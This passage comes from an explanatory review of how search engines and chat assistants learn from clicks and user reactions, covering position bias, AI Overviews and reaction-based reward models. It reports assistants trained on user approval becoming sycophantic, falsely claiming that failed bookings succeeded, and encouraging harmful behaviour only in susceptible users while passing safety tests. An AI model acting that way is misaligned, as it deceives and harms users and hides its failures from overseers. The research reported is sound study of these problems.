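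The models also require each item's position, and citations have no obvious rank. In spring 2025, Google's desktop page highlighted up to three sources beside an Overview, while a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". The sources can also change between identical searches. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeatedly sent the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini, sometimes only ten minutes apart, and found that the cited websites varied substantially. This variation is not a reliable substitute for deliberate swaps in measuring position bias, because the answer's wording changes along with its citations and either could explain a difference in clicks.

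In a list, a user who examines a result either clicks it or skips it. When the search engine writes an answer, people read that first and may then have no reason to click. A click on C's citation could mean that the reader wants more detail from C, or that they doubt the sentence citing C and want to check it. A missing click is no evidence that the reader rejected C.

The last assumption is that an analyst can tell what it means when a user stops. The simplest satisfaction model relies on the last click, but a user who reads the answer and leaves may not have clicked anything.

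### Clicks and exits after AI Overviews

The Pew Research Center measured how often people leave like this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 900 US adults on a representative panel, who installed software that recorded their web browsing throughout March 2025 and made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. The researchers inferred what each person did next from the next web address in the record, and counted a session as over if the person left the browser for at least five seconds.

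About 18% of the searches produced an Overview.

| Next action | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

By subtraction, roughly two-thirds of visits in each column led to another Google search or to a site not among the listed links.

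The recordings contained web addresses but not the pages, so the researchers ran the searches again on 10 and 11 April. Some people may not have seen the Overview that Google produced in April, and others may have seen one that had since disappeared. If these errors were random, they would make the difference between the two columns look smaller than it was. In *SearchLog*, He, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension that avoids this problem by saving the page, including any AI summary, at the time of the search. It also records scrolling and the text under the pointer. They built it for laboratory studies and have tested it only on scripted searches.

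The more serious difficulty is that Google chooses which searches get an Overview. Longer queries and those that begin with a question word get one more often, and people asking a simple question may be less likely to click anyway. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the query and for each person's habits. But the wording of a query doesn't fully show what someone needed, and the researchers make no causal claims. Even a causal estimate of exits wouldn't show whether the Overviews helped, because the 26% includes people who got their answer, people who gave up and people who believed something false.

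### Did people leave satisfied?

A randomized experiment can at least show what Overviews cause. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US desktop Chrome users and observed their searches for two weeks. A browser extension hid all Overviews from 374 of them and moved the other results up, while 396 saw Google's normal pages.

According to PPC Land, the revised results show 0.37 clicks on outside websites per search when an Overview appeared, and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The share of searches with no outside click was 73% with the Overview and 54% without. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

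Pew's click rates are much lower than Agarwal and Sen's. On pages without an Overview, 15% of visits by Pew's panel led to a click on a result, whereas Agarwal and Sen recorded an outside click in about half of such searches. Pew could not match a click to a result that had dropped off the page by April, which probably explains part of the gap. Its comparison between pages with and without an Overview is therefore more trustworthy than either of its click rates alone.

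At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information, and how easily they found what they wanted. The average ratings were almost identical whether or not people had seen Overviews. An analyst who counted every search without a click as a failure would have reported a large drop in success that did not appear in users' ratings.

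However, the survey was a coarse measure. Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches and raised the share of those searches that ended without an outside click by 19 percentage points, so they changed the outcome of only about eight searches in a hundred. A single rating for two weeks of searching may not reflect good or bad experiences in so few searches. Some people may also have saved time while others gave up, and the average would hide both. Asking people just after they left the page would have been more informative.

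A third group of 295 people got AI Mode, Google's chat interface, for every search. Searches are harder to count in a chat, because a follow-up message may be a new question, a refinement of the last one or a thank-you. Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation as one search. People in this group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for all searches on the normal pages, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. Many dropped out or installed software to get around AI Mode, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, clicks fell in both experiments while satisfaction fell in only one, which suggests that a fall in clicks doesn't have a fixed meaning.

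Microsoft found the same ambiguity in its experiments. Hwang and colleagues describe a new ranking model that raised clicks but reduced the number of searches that their system classified as successful without a click. In another experiment, clicks fell and successful searches without a click rose. Both times, the engineers decided to investigate further instead of launching or rejecting the change. The system infers success partly from scrolling and time on the page, so Microsoft doesn't use it when a redesign removes the signals it needs.

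Citations can also attract many more clicks than Pew found. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in late 2024. Some saw the usual list of articles, and others also saw a written answer above it that cited up to five articles. When readers saw the answer, the share of searches followed by a click on the list fell by 21 percentage points, but 14% of searches led to a click on a cited article. The share followed by another search, without an article click, rose by 11 points. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups.

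These readers were on a newspaper's website, presumably to read articles, which may explain why they opened the sources more often than Google's users did. The extra searches could mean that the answers made readers curious or that the answers left something out. Lee and colleagues did not measure satisfaction. They also report that readers consumed 82% more information, but this measure counts every displayed answer, whether or not anyone read it. The time readers spent on search and article pages also increased.

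Satisfaction is also a limited measure of success. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered health questions using ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. They were right less often when the Overview contained a wrong answer. A satisfaction survey could miss such errors.

### What people read before they click or leave

*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 36 people in a laboratory in Melbourne. Each person completed ten tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. For each task, they saw a copy of a Google page with an Overview above ten ranked results, and could open results until they felt they had found what they needed.

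On average, people spent about 27 seconds looking at the Overview and 15 seconds on all ten results, even though the results contained 2.8 times as many words. They still looked at the first result more than the second, and clicks still fell with rank. But the first result received only 9% of the looking time. In a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, which Allawati and colleagues use for comparison, the first result received 31% on a page with only links and 20% on a page with a short direct answer at the top. With an Overview, the first link gets about as much attention as the fourth or fifth used to get, though the two studies had different participants and page designs.

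Some participants used the links to check the Overview. Of the 33 who commented on trust, eight mentioned a need to verify AI summaries. The study cannot show how people use citations, because the researchers removed citations from the Overviews. Participants also couldn't rephrase a query, which people often do after a poor answer.

The old assumptions hold up better for the ranked links below an Overview. They are still separate items in known positions, and people still decide whether to open each one they consider. A simple extension of the cascade model treats the Overview as an extra item at the top that can end the search without a click. If a share e of people never get past it, whatever their reason, then:

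P(click at position k, with Overview) = (1 − e) × P(click at position k, without Overview)

This predicts the same proportional drop at every rank. Agarwal and Sen's first draft gives clicks per search by rank for Overviews at the top of the page:

| Rank of result | Overview hidden | Overview shown | Share of clicks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 44% |
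| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 40% |

Rounding the click rates to two decimal places could alone account for the differences in the last column, so the data fit an e of about one half. The links also seem to keep their relative shares of attention, because in the eye-tracking data people looked at the first result about 1.5 times as long as the second, both with an Overview and on Wu and colleagues' page of links.

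This is useful for training a ranker, since inverse propensity scoring needs only the ratios between positions. Weights estimated on ordinary pages may still work reasonably well for comparing two links under the same Overview. Problems arise when an analyst mixes pages with and without Overviews. A guide that always appears under an Overview would get about half as many clicks as an equally good guide that never does. Doubling the first guide's clicks would be the right correction if people had failed to see the link, but not if they saw it and no longer needed it, because then its attractiveness had fallen. The analyst can't tell from the clicks which of these happened.

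### Dividing one reaction among three stages

A search engine can train its ranker directly on a click on result C, because the click is feedback about that result, whereas a thumbs-down on a written answer is feedback about every stage that produced it. The engine rewrites the request as one or more searches, retrieves passages, and writes a response from them. For the loose tap, the engine might have dropped the word "bathroom" when rewriting the request, retrieved a guide to the wrong kind of tap, or written the steps in the wrong order. The user's reaction could be the same in all three cases. Deciding which stage to change is called the credit assignment problem.

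It resembles the problem of separating attention from attractiveness. Suppose an answer succeeds only if all three stages work, with probabilities q for rewriting, r for retrieval and w for writing:

P(success) = q × r × w

If users approve of 60% of answers, retrieval might fail 40% of the time while the other stages work perfectly, or writing might be the only weak stage. Approval would also be 60% if rewriting succeeded 80% of the time, retrieval succeeded 75% of the time, and writing were perfect. Collecting more reactions would not help distinguish between these explanations.

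Engineers can learn more by changing one stage at random. If a new retrieval system raises approval from 60% to 72% while the other stages stay the same, then in this model it succeeds 1.2 times as often as the old one, and the engineers can adopt it without knowing q or w. However, the experiment measures only the retrieval system as a whole, whereas clicks on a list give separate evidence about individual pages for each query. The engine can also save its rewritten searches and retrieved passages for paid judges to grade, but clicks were attractive because they avoided that cost.

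### Feedback on each stage

In *NExT-Search*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose letting users correct each stage. In their example, someone asks an engine to plan a trip to an academic conference. The engine shows the searches it intends to run, and the user deletes one about sightseeing, adds one about registration fees and moves the search for conference dates ahead of the one for flights. The user then marks an outdated document as irrelevant, ranks the organizers' announcement above a news article and, finally, corrects the dates in the written answer. After each correction, the engine reruns the stages that follow.

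Dai and colleagues call this User Debug Mode. Each correction becomes training data for the stage where it was made: the original and revised searches for rewriting, the relevance marks for retrieval, and the edits for writing. For people who don't want to do this much work, Shadow User Mode uses a software agent that learns their preferences from their past behaviour. The agent suggests corrections for the person to confirm, and over time it could make more corrections itself. Dai and colleagues also propose a "feedback store", where users could sell their corrected search procedures to people with similar problems.

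The researchers left building and testing the system to future work. It is unclear whether enough people would take part. Those who did would probably be more patient and expert than most users, so their corrections would have the same selection problem as survey answers. Another problem is that the agent's suggestions are predictions from earlier clicks and browsing. If it learned that someone often clicks sensational headlines, it might move sensational sources up the list, and the engine would then train on that choice as if it were new evidence of what the person wanted.

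Users also can't correct mistakes they don't recognize. The person planning a trip can check the conference dates on the official website, but someone asking whether a medical treatment works may not know the answer is wrong. Stage-by-stage feedback would show where users saw a problem, which may not be where it began. A wrong date in the answer could have come from an outdated document, and if the user edits only the final text, that feedback won't reveal the retrieval error.

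The retrieval stage would also bring back position bias, because users are likely to check only the first few documents. But the documents are separate items with known positions, so a click model could correct the relevance marks much as it corrects clicks.

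## What happens when chat assistants are trained on user reactions?

A chat assistant usually shows one reply at a time, so its log has no list of competing items and no positions to correct for. The log does contain users' reactions, which include pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, adding a heart, asking for another version, writing a complaint, sending another message or leaving. Most replies get no explicit reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that about one message in a thousand from Meta's chatbot gets a heart. Users might also press the heart for reasons other than the quality of the reply.

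### From a reaction to a reward

A new version of an assistant writes replies that nobody has reacted to yet. Engineers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would react. It takes the conversation so far, x, and a reply, y, and produces a score u(x, y), which the function σ converts into a probability. If s is 1 when a logged reply got the reaction and 0 when it didn't, training minimizes:

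loss = −[s × log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) × log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

A model can be trained to predict how users will react to a reply, just as a click model predicts whether they will click an item. Engineers then use its predictions as scores to train the assistant. In rejection sampling, the assistant writes several replies to a logged message, and engineers train it to imitate the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the assistant keeps writing new replies, and each round of training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Reinforcement learning optimizes the score much further, so it also reinforces more replies whose scores are too high.

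Reward models can also learn from paid annotators, who typically see two replies to the same message and choose one:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Both replies follow the same conversation, so anything that depends only on the conversation cancels out. A thumbs-up has no such comparison.

### What a heart rewards

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, using a million replies from Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. The model predicted hearts well. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with how often real users gave those versions hearts.

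The researchers then trained three assistants that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. All three also learned from annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Users got one of the three at random, and each assistant answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
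|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both assistants trained on heart reactions were more cheerful and ended about half as many replies with a question. The one trained with more weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give hearts as they leave. The reward model therefore scored replies higher for containing a farewell, even though a pleasant conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart.

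But the extra farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. They appeared in about 2% more of the messages, so even if each doubled the chance of a heart, the heart rate would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The 9.7% gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the test treats every message as independent and one user can give many hearts.

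### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort at Meta. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them for entertainment and company. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model in about a year, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

For each version, the team collected recent conversations and asked trained annotators to rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team trained a preference model on these rankings and separate models on users' reactions, then used rejection sampling and reinforcement learning to train the next assistant. They compared the new assistant with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

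The tests mainly measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among people who were active at all. Depth can rise just because light users stop coming, so it needs to be read alongside breadth. The win rates in the table are the share of cases in which the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

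| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

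The largest gain in breadth (8.8%) and the largest gain in depth (19.4%) came from different versions. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, although version 8's breadth estimate was slightly negative and well within the margin of error.

Some of the gains had little to do with reward models. Version 9 let users ask their characters for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only version. In version 10, characters could also send pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's gain.

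The team modelled five reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They used only continuation and thumbs-up, as extra scores for choosing replies in rejection sampling. No reported test compares versions with and without these scores, so the table can't show how much the reactions contributed.

Meta's goal throughout was engagement, and even the annotators judged how engaging a reply was. The experiments can therefore show when a signal misled Meta about engagement, but they did not measure user satisfaction. Like a longer session in a video feed, a longer chat with a character doesn't necessarily mean that the user is more satisfied. Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes for users, although the correlation doesn't show that the use caused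 them.

### Faults in reaction-based rewards

Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They describe four faults but give no figures for how often each occurs.

One problem is delayed feedback. People often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. Suppose someone asks the assistant about a loose tap. If it asks which part is loose, one user in 1,000 gives that question a thumbs-up, and ten in 1,000 give one to the precise answer that follows. If it writes a long answer covering every kind of tap, five in 1,000 give that answer a thumbs-up. Asking first therefore gets 11 thumbs-up per 1,000 users, compared with five for the long answer, but a reward model that scores each reply separately rates the long answer five times as high as the question. Meta optimized one reply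 at a time, so its training could not credit a clarifying question for a thumbs-up on a later reply.

Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, when the assistant says things like "have a good night". Nie and colleagues warn that rewarding these replies encourages flattery. The farewells in the heart experiment are independent evidence of this problem.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose these two uses receive equal numbers of reactions, and 90% are positive for role-play but 20% for image generation. A model that always predicts approval for role-play and disapproval for images would be right 85% of the time without learning anything about reply quality.

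The fourth fault is carry-over from earlier turns. A user who loved one reply may still be in a good mood when the next arrives, and the reward model can learn to detect that mood instead of the quality of the new reply.

The last two faults do less harm when training compares replies to the same message, because a user's mood or a popular use raises all those replies' scores together. They matter more when scores are compared across conversations. Meta's rejection sampling kept the best reply only if its score passed a fixed threshold, so a reward model with these faults would select too many conversations from popular uses and cheerful users. The preference model caused a similar problem because it gave lower scores to longer conversations. When the team selected "difficult" messages by their low average scores, they got four times too many from role-play and romance. They switched to selecting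 messages whose candidate replies had widely varying scores, because raising or lowering every reply's score by the same amount doesn't change how much the scores vary.

Han and colleagues also found that the heart model sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users seldom react well when an assistant declines a request, even if it is right to. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

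Fixing the reward model does not prevent every unwanted change in the assistant's style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The assistant still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per reply to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Version 12

Version 12 was the clearest failure. Breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7%). Yet the preference model scored Version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of user conversations, the highest rate for any version. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that Version 12 had learned to write replies that raised the score without making users more engaged.

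The 70.7% comes from the preference model, which learned from annotators' rankings rather than thumbs-up data. Nie and colleagues used that model's scores to guide reinforcement learning. They also describe the reward in general terms as a combination of preference scores and predicted reactions, and cite version 12 as a reason for keeping reaction models out of reinforcement learning. But they never state that version 12 optimized predicted reactions. The failure is therefore better evidence about learned rewards in general than about thumbs-up data.

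Any imperfect score has this weakness. If its errors vary as much as the true quality of the replies, picking the highest-scoring reply improves quality by only about half as much as the score suggests. Meta's preference models also quickly became less accurate on newer chats. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of interactive chats from that period, but on only 50% to 51% of those in later batches, which is about chance level.

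After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%. The evidence for that limit is weak, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. Version 12 stands out more for the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 percentage points, compared with 11 points for version 14 and 3 points for version 11. But one failure is not enough to establish a safe limit for either measure.

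### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tended to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

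The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1, the honest reply scores higher overall as long as predicted ratings have a weight below 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00, although neither reward model has changed.

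OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data. That data probably contributed, but the explanation doesn't show how much.

User reactions also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, and the company's other evaluations looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. If people approve of flattery, a test based on their approval will favour the flattery that the reward encouraged.

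Return visits did not reveal the problem either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that a version called HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

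In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive still wanted to make more use of one-click feedback from users, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) that Low (2025) reprinted. He thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of using this feedback, and the approach had substantially increased the number of daily users.

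### How much do people reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the common explanation that people teach models to flatter by preferring replies that agree with them. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human choices. For each dataset, they calculated how often people chose the more agreeable reply minus how often they chose the less agreeable one.

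| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was modest, and it was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The most relevant exception was Chatbot Arena, where real users showed a much stronger preference for agreement with moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. These users were comparing two replies, not giving a thumbs up or down in a private chat, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in ChatGPT.

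People also differ in what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that flattery irritated some people, while others facing trauma or isolation sought affirmation. A thumbs-up from someone in the second group may truthfully report satisfaction without showing that the reply was in their interest.

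### Training that singles out a few users

If only some users reward harmful replies, an assistant could learn to treat those users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

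When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged substance abuse and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking setting, where the tool failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

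Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and the other 2% approve only of harmful encouragement. A model would get 98% approval by giving everyone good advice and 2% by giving everyone harmful encouragement. It would get 100% by telling the groups apart and giving each the reply it approves of, so training on approval creates an incentive to do that. A company that looked only at averages would see a two-point improvement and no sign of harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the model trained on user reactions and the original.

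Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began subtly discouraging people from booking at all.

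The main limitation is that a language model simulated the users, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to give exploitable feedback. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users if they exist and the conversation contains clues to who they are, but not how many real users would reward harmful replies.

Han and colleagues later ran a test with real users but did not check whether the assistant treated susceptible people differently, so the targeting result remains untested outside simulation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal information can increase inappropriate agreement even without further training. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by about seven percentage points.

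### Learning from what users write

A written correction contains much more information than a thumbs-down. If someone replies "Could you provide more details?", the assistant can use the request to write a better answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using WildChat, a collection of over a million real ChatGPT conversations. They estimated that 26.5% of user messages were new attempts that contained feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

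Their method works as follows:

1. Find a message in which the user asks for a correction or improvement.
2. Have the model rewrite its previous reply with that message in view.
3. Discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and filter out other low-quality examples.
4. Train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

The method also gives the model a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 72.6% of the time. A second method, which used a reward model to choose replies that suited each user, won 74.0% of the time.

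A control experiment helps to separate the effect of the feedback from that of extra training. Another language model compared replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites made without seeing the user's feedback raised this to 46.3%, and using the feedback raised it to 52.0%. The feedback accounted for roughly six points of the 19.5-point gain.

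Filtering mattered even more, raising the gain in one set of tests from 2.5 points to 23.4. Jin and colleagues attribute this to noise in the conversations, including poor requests and harmful feedback. But the filter relies on a reward model, so any bias in that model can pass into the assistant. The evaluation also rewarded replies that suited the user and did not test for sycophancy.

For mathematics, the researchers simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong without giving the right answer. Training on these conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users' objections were based on errors that human experts had already marked, whereas real users would sometimes object to a correct step.

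*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a related method that learns from users' follow-up messages. It works out how the model would have replied with the user's next message already in its input, then trains the model to reply more like that in the first place. Training on WildChat conversations this way improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities.

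The gains depend on how the training uses the feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and another collection of real conversations and found that users' follow-up messages were a noisy learning signal. Simply training a model to favor replies that drew positive messages and avoid those that drew negative ones could make it worse. A negative message may mean that the reply was poor, that the user's first request was unclear, or that a good reply gave the user a new idea.

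## Could a model of feedback habits correct training on conversations?

The position-based model corrects clicks by estimating how likely people are to look at each position. A chat has turns instead of positions, and Nie and colleagues observed at Meta that thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations. The closest analogue of the position-based model would therefore be:

P(thumbs-up at turn t) = r_t × q(y)

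Here r_t is the chance that a user considers rating a reply at turn t. The other factor, approval q(y), is the chance that a user who considers rating reply y gives it a thumbs-up. This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose users consider rating 10% of replies at the end of a conversation and 2% in the middle.

| Reply | r | Approval | Thumbs-up rate | Rate divided by r |
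|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell at the end | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| Explanation in the middle | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.90 |

A reward model trained on the raw thumbs-up would score the farewell more than three times as high as the explanation. Dividing by r corrects this, so the explanation scores higher.

Real ratings can be even scarcer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of conversations between 372 people and Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A small r makes the corrected estimates very noisy. An analyst would need nearly 18,000 showings of the explanation to estimate its approval with a standard error of 0.05, according to the variance formula for inverse propensity scoring. An assistant seldom writes exactly the same reply twice, so a reward model would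 have to pool many similar replies.

### Where would r come from?

Engineers can measure position bias by moving one search result between positions, but they can't easily move a farewell, which belongs at the end of a conversation. The farewell's thumbs-up rate of 0.06 could come from an r of 0.10 and an approval of 0.60, or from an r of 0.20 and an approval of 0.30. More data of the same kind cannot show which pair is correct, as with ranked lists whose positions are not linked.

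Feedback habits also differ between services. Liu and colleagues labelled the feedback that users wrote in their messages. In LMSYS, a public collection of conversations, more of it came in later turns, while in WildChat it was spread more evenly. The LMSYS pattern is not an estimate of r, since users may complain more in later turns because the replies have got worse.

Thumbs-down add information, but they also add an unknown. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, consider a system in which satisfied and dissatisfied users have different chances of leaving a rating. For each topic, the log supplies two counts, but there are three unknowns. Suppose 1,000 replies on one topic get ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. All of these explanations fit:

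| Share of replies that satisfied the user | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 5% |

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco simulated sparse user ratings for a public collection of replies that GPT-4 had graded. About 62% of the replies were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive, because dissatisfied users rated more often. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about response rates missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points. The researchers then gave a model rough estimates of those rates, about 7% for satisfied users and about 2.5 times that for dissatisfied users. It estimated that 55% of the replies were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

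The improvement depended on assumptions that suited the simulation, in which satisfied users responded 7% of the time on average. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by only 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can estimate the necessary rates from its own feedback data without knowing the quality of its replies. That seems too optimistic, because in the table above the same counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down could arise whether dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond as satisfied ones or only a quarter as likely. The company would need outside evidence, such as a survey of people who didn't leave a rating, to tell which is true.

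Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, let the chance of a reaction vary from reply to reply. Their example is copying. A user copies a reply only if they like it and are inclined to copy, and people often copy answers to factual questions but seldom copy casual chat. One neural network estimates q from the text of the conversation and reply, and another estimates r. For each reply with no reaction, the method calculates the chance that the user liked it anyway:

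P(liked, given no reaction) = q × (1 − r) / (1 − q × r)

It then adjusts both networks to fit these probabilities, and repeats. The position-based model treats a result nobody clicked in the same way. In the example, a missing thumbs-up lowers the explanation's estimated approval only from 0.90 to about 0.898, because users seldom rate replies in the middle of a conversation. It lowers the farewell's from 0.60 to about 0.574.

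Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the calculated probabilities are correct. The log alone can't guarantee that they are, because both networks take the same text as input and different combinations of their outputs could explain the same feedback.

In a test on a safety dataset with simulated reactions, the method explained 79% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 55% for a model that treated every reply without a reaction as disliked. However, the simulation gave every liked reply the same chance of a reaction, so the test shows that the method can handle missing reactions, but not that it can correct for a chance that varies between liked replies.

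### Replies that change their own chance of a rating

If r depended only on the turn, training often wouldn't need the correction. Replies to the same message come at the same turn, so r cancels when training compares them, just as the user's mood does. With an r of 0.02, replies with approvals of 0.90 and 0.60 have thumbs-up rates of 0.018 and 0.012, and dividing both by 0.02 doesn't change their order. The correction matters when training compares scores across conversations. If engineers kept only replies with a predicted thumbs-up rate above 0.05, they would keep the farewell and discard the explanation.

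The problem is more serious when a reply changes r. Suppose a user asks mid-conversation how to fix a loose tap. The assistant could explain the repair, or it could give a brief tip and wish the user good luck. The second reply ends the conversation, and users are more likely to consider rating when they leave. If 60% approve of it and r rises to 0.10, its thumbs-up rate is 0.06, compared with 0.018 for the explanation. r no longer cancels, even though both replies answer the same message.

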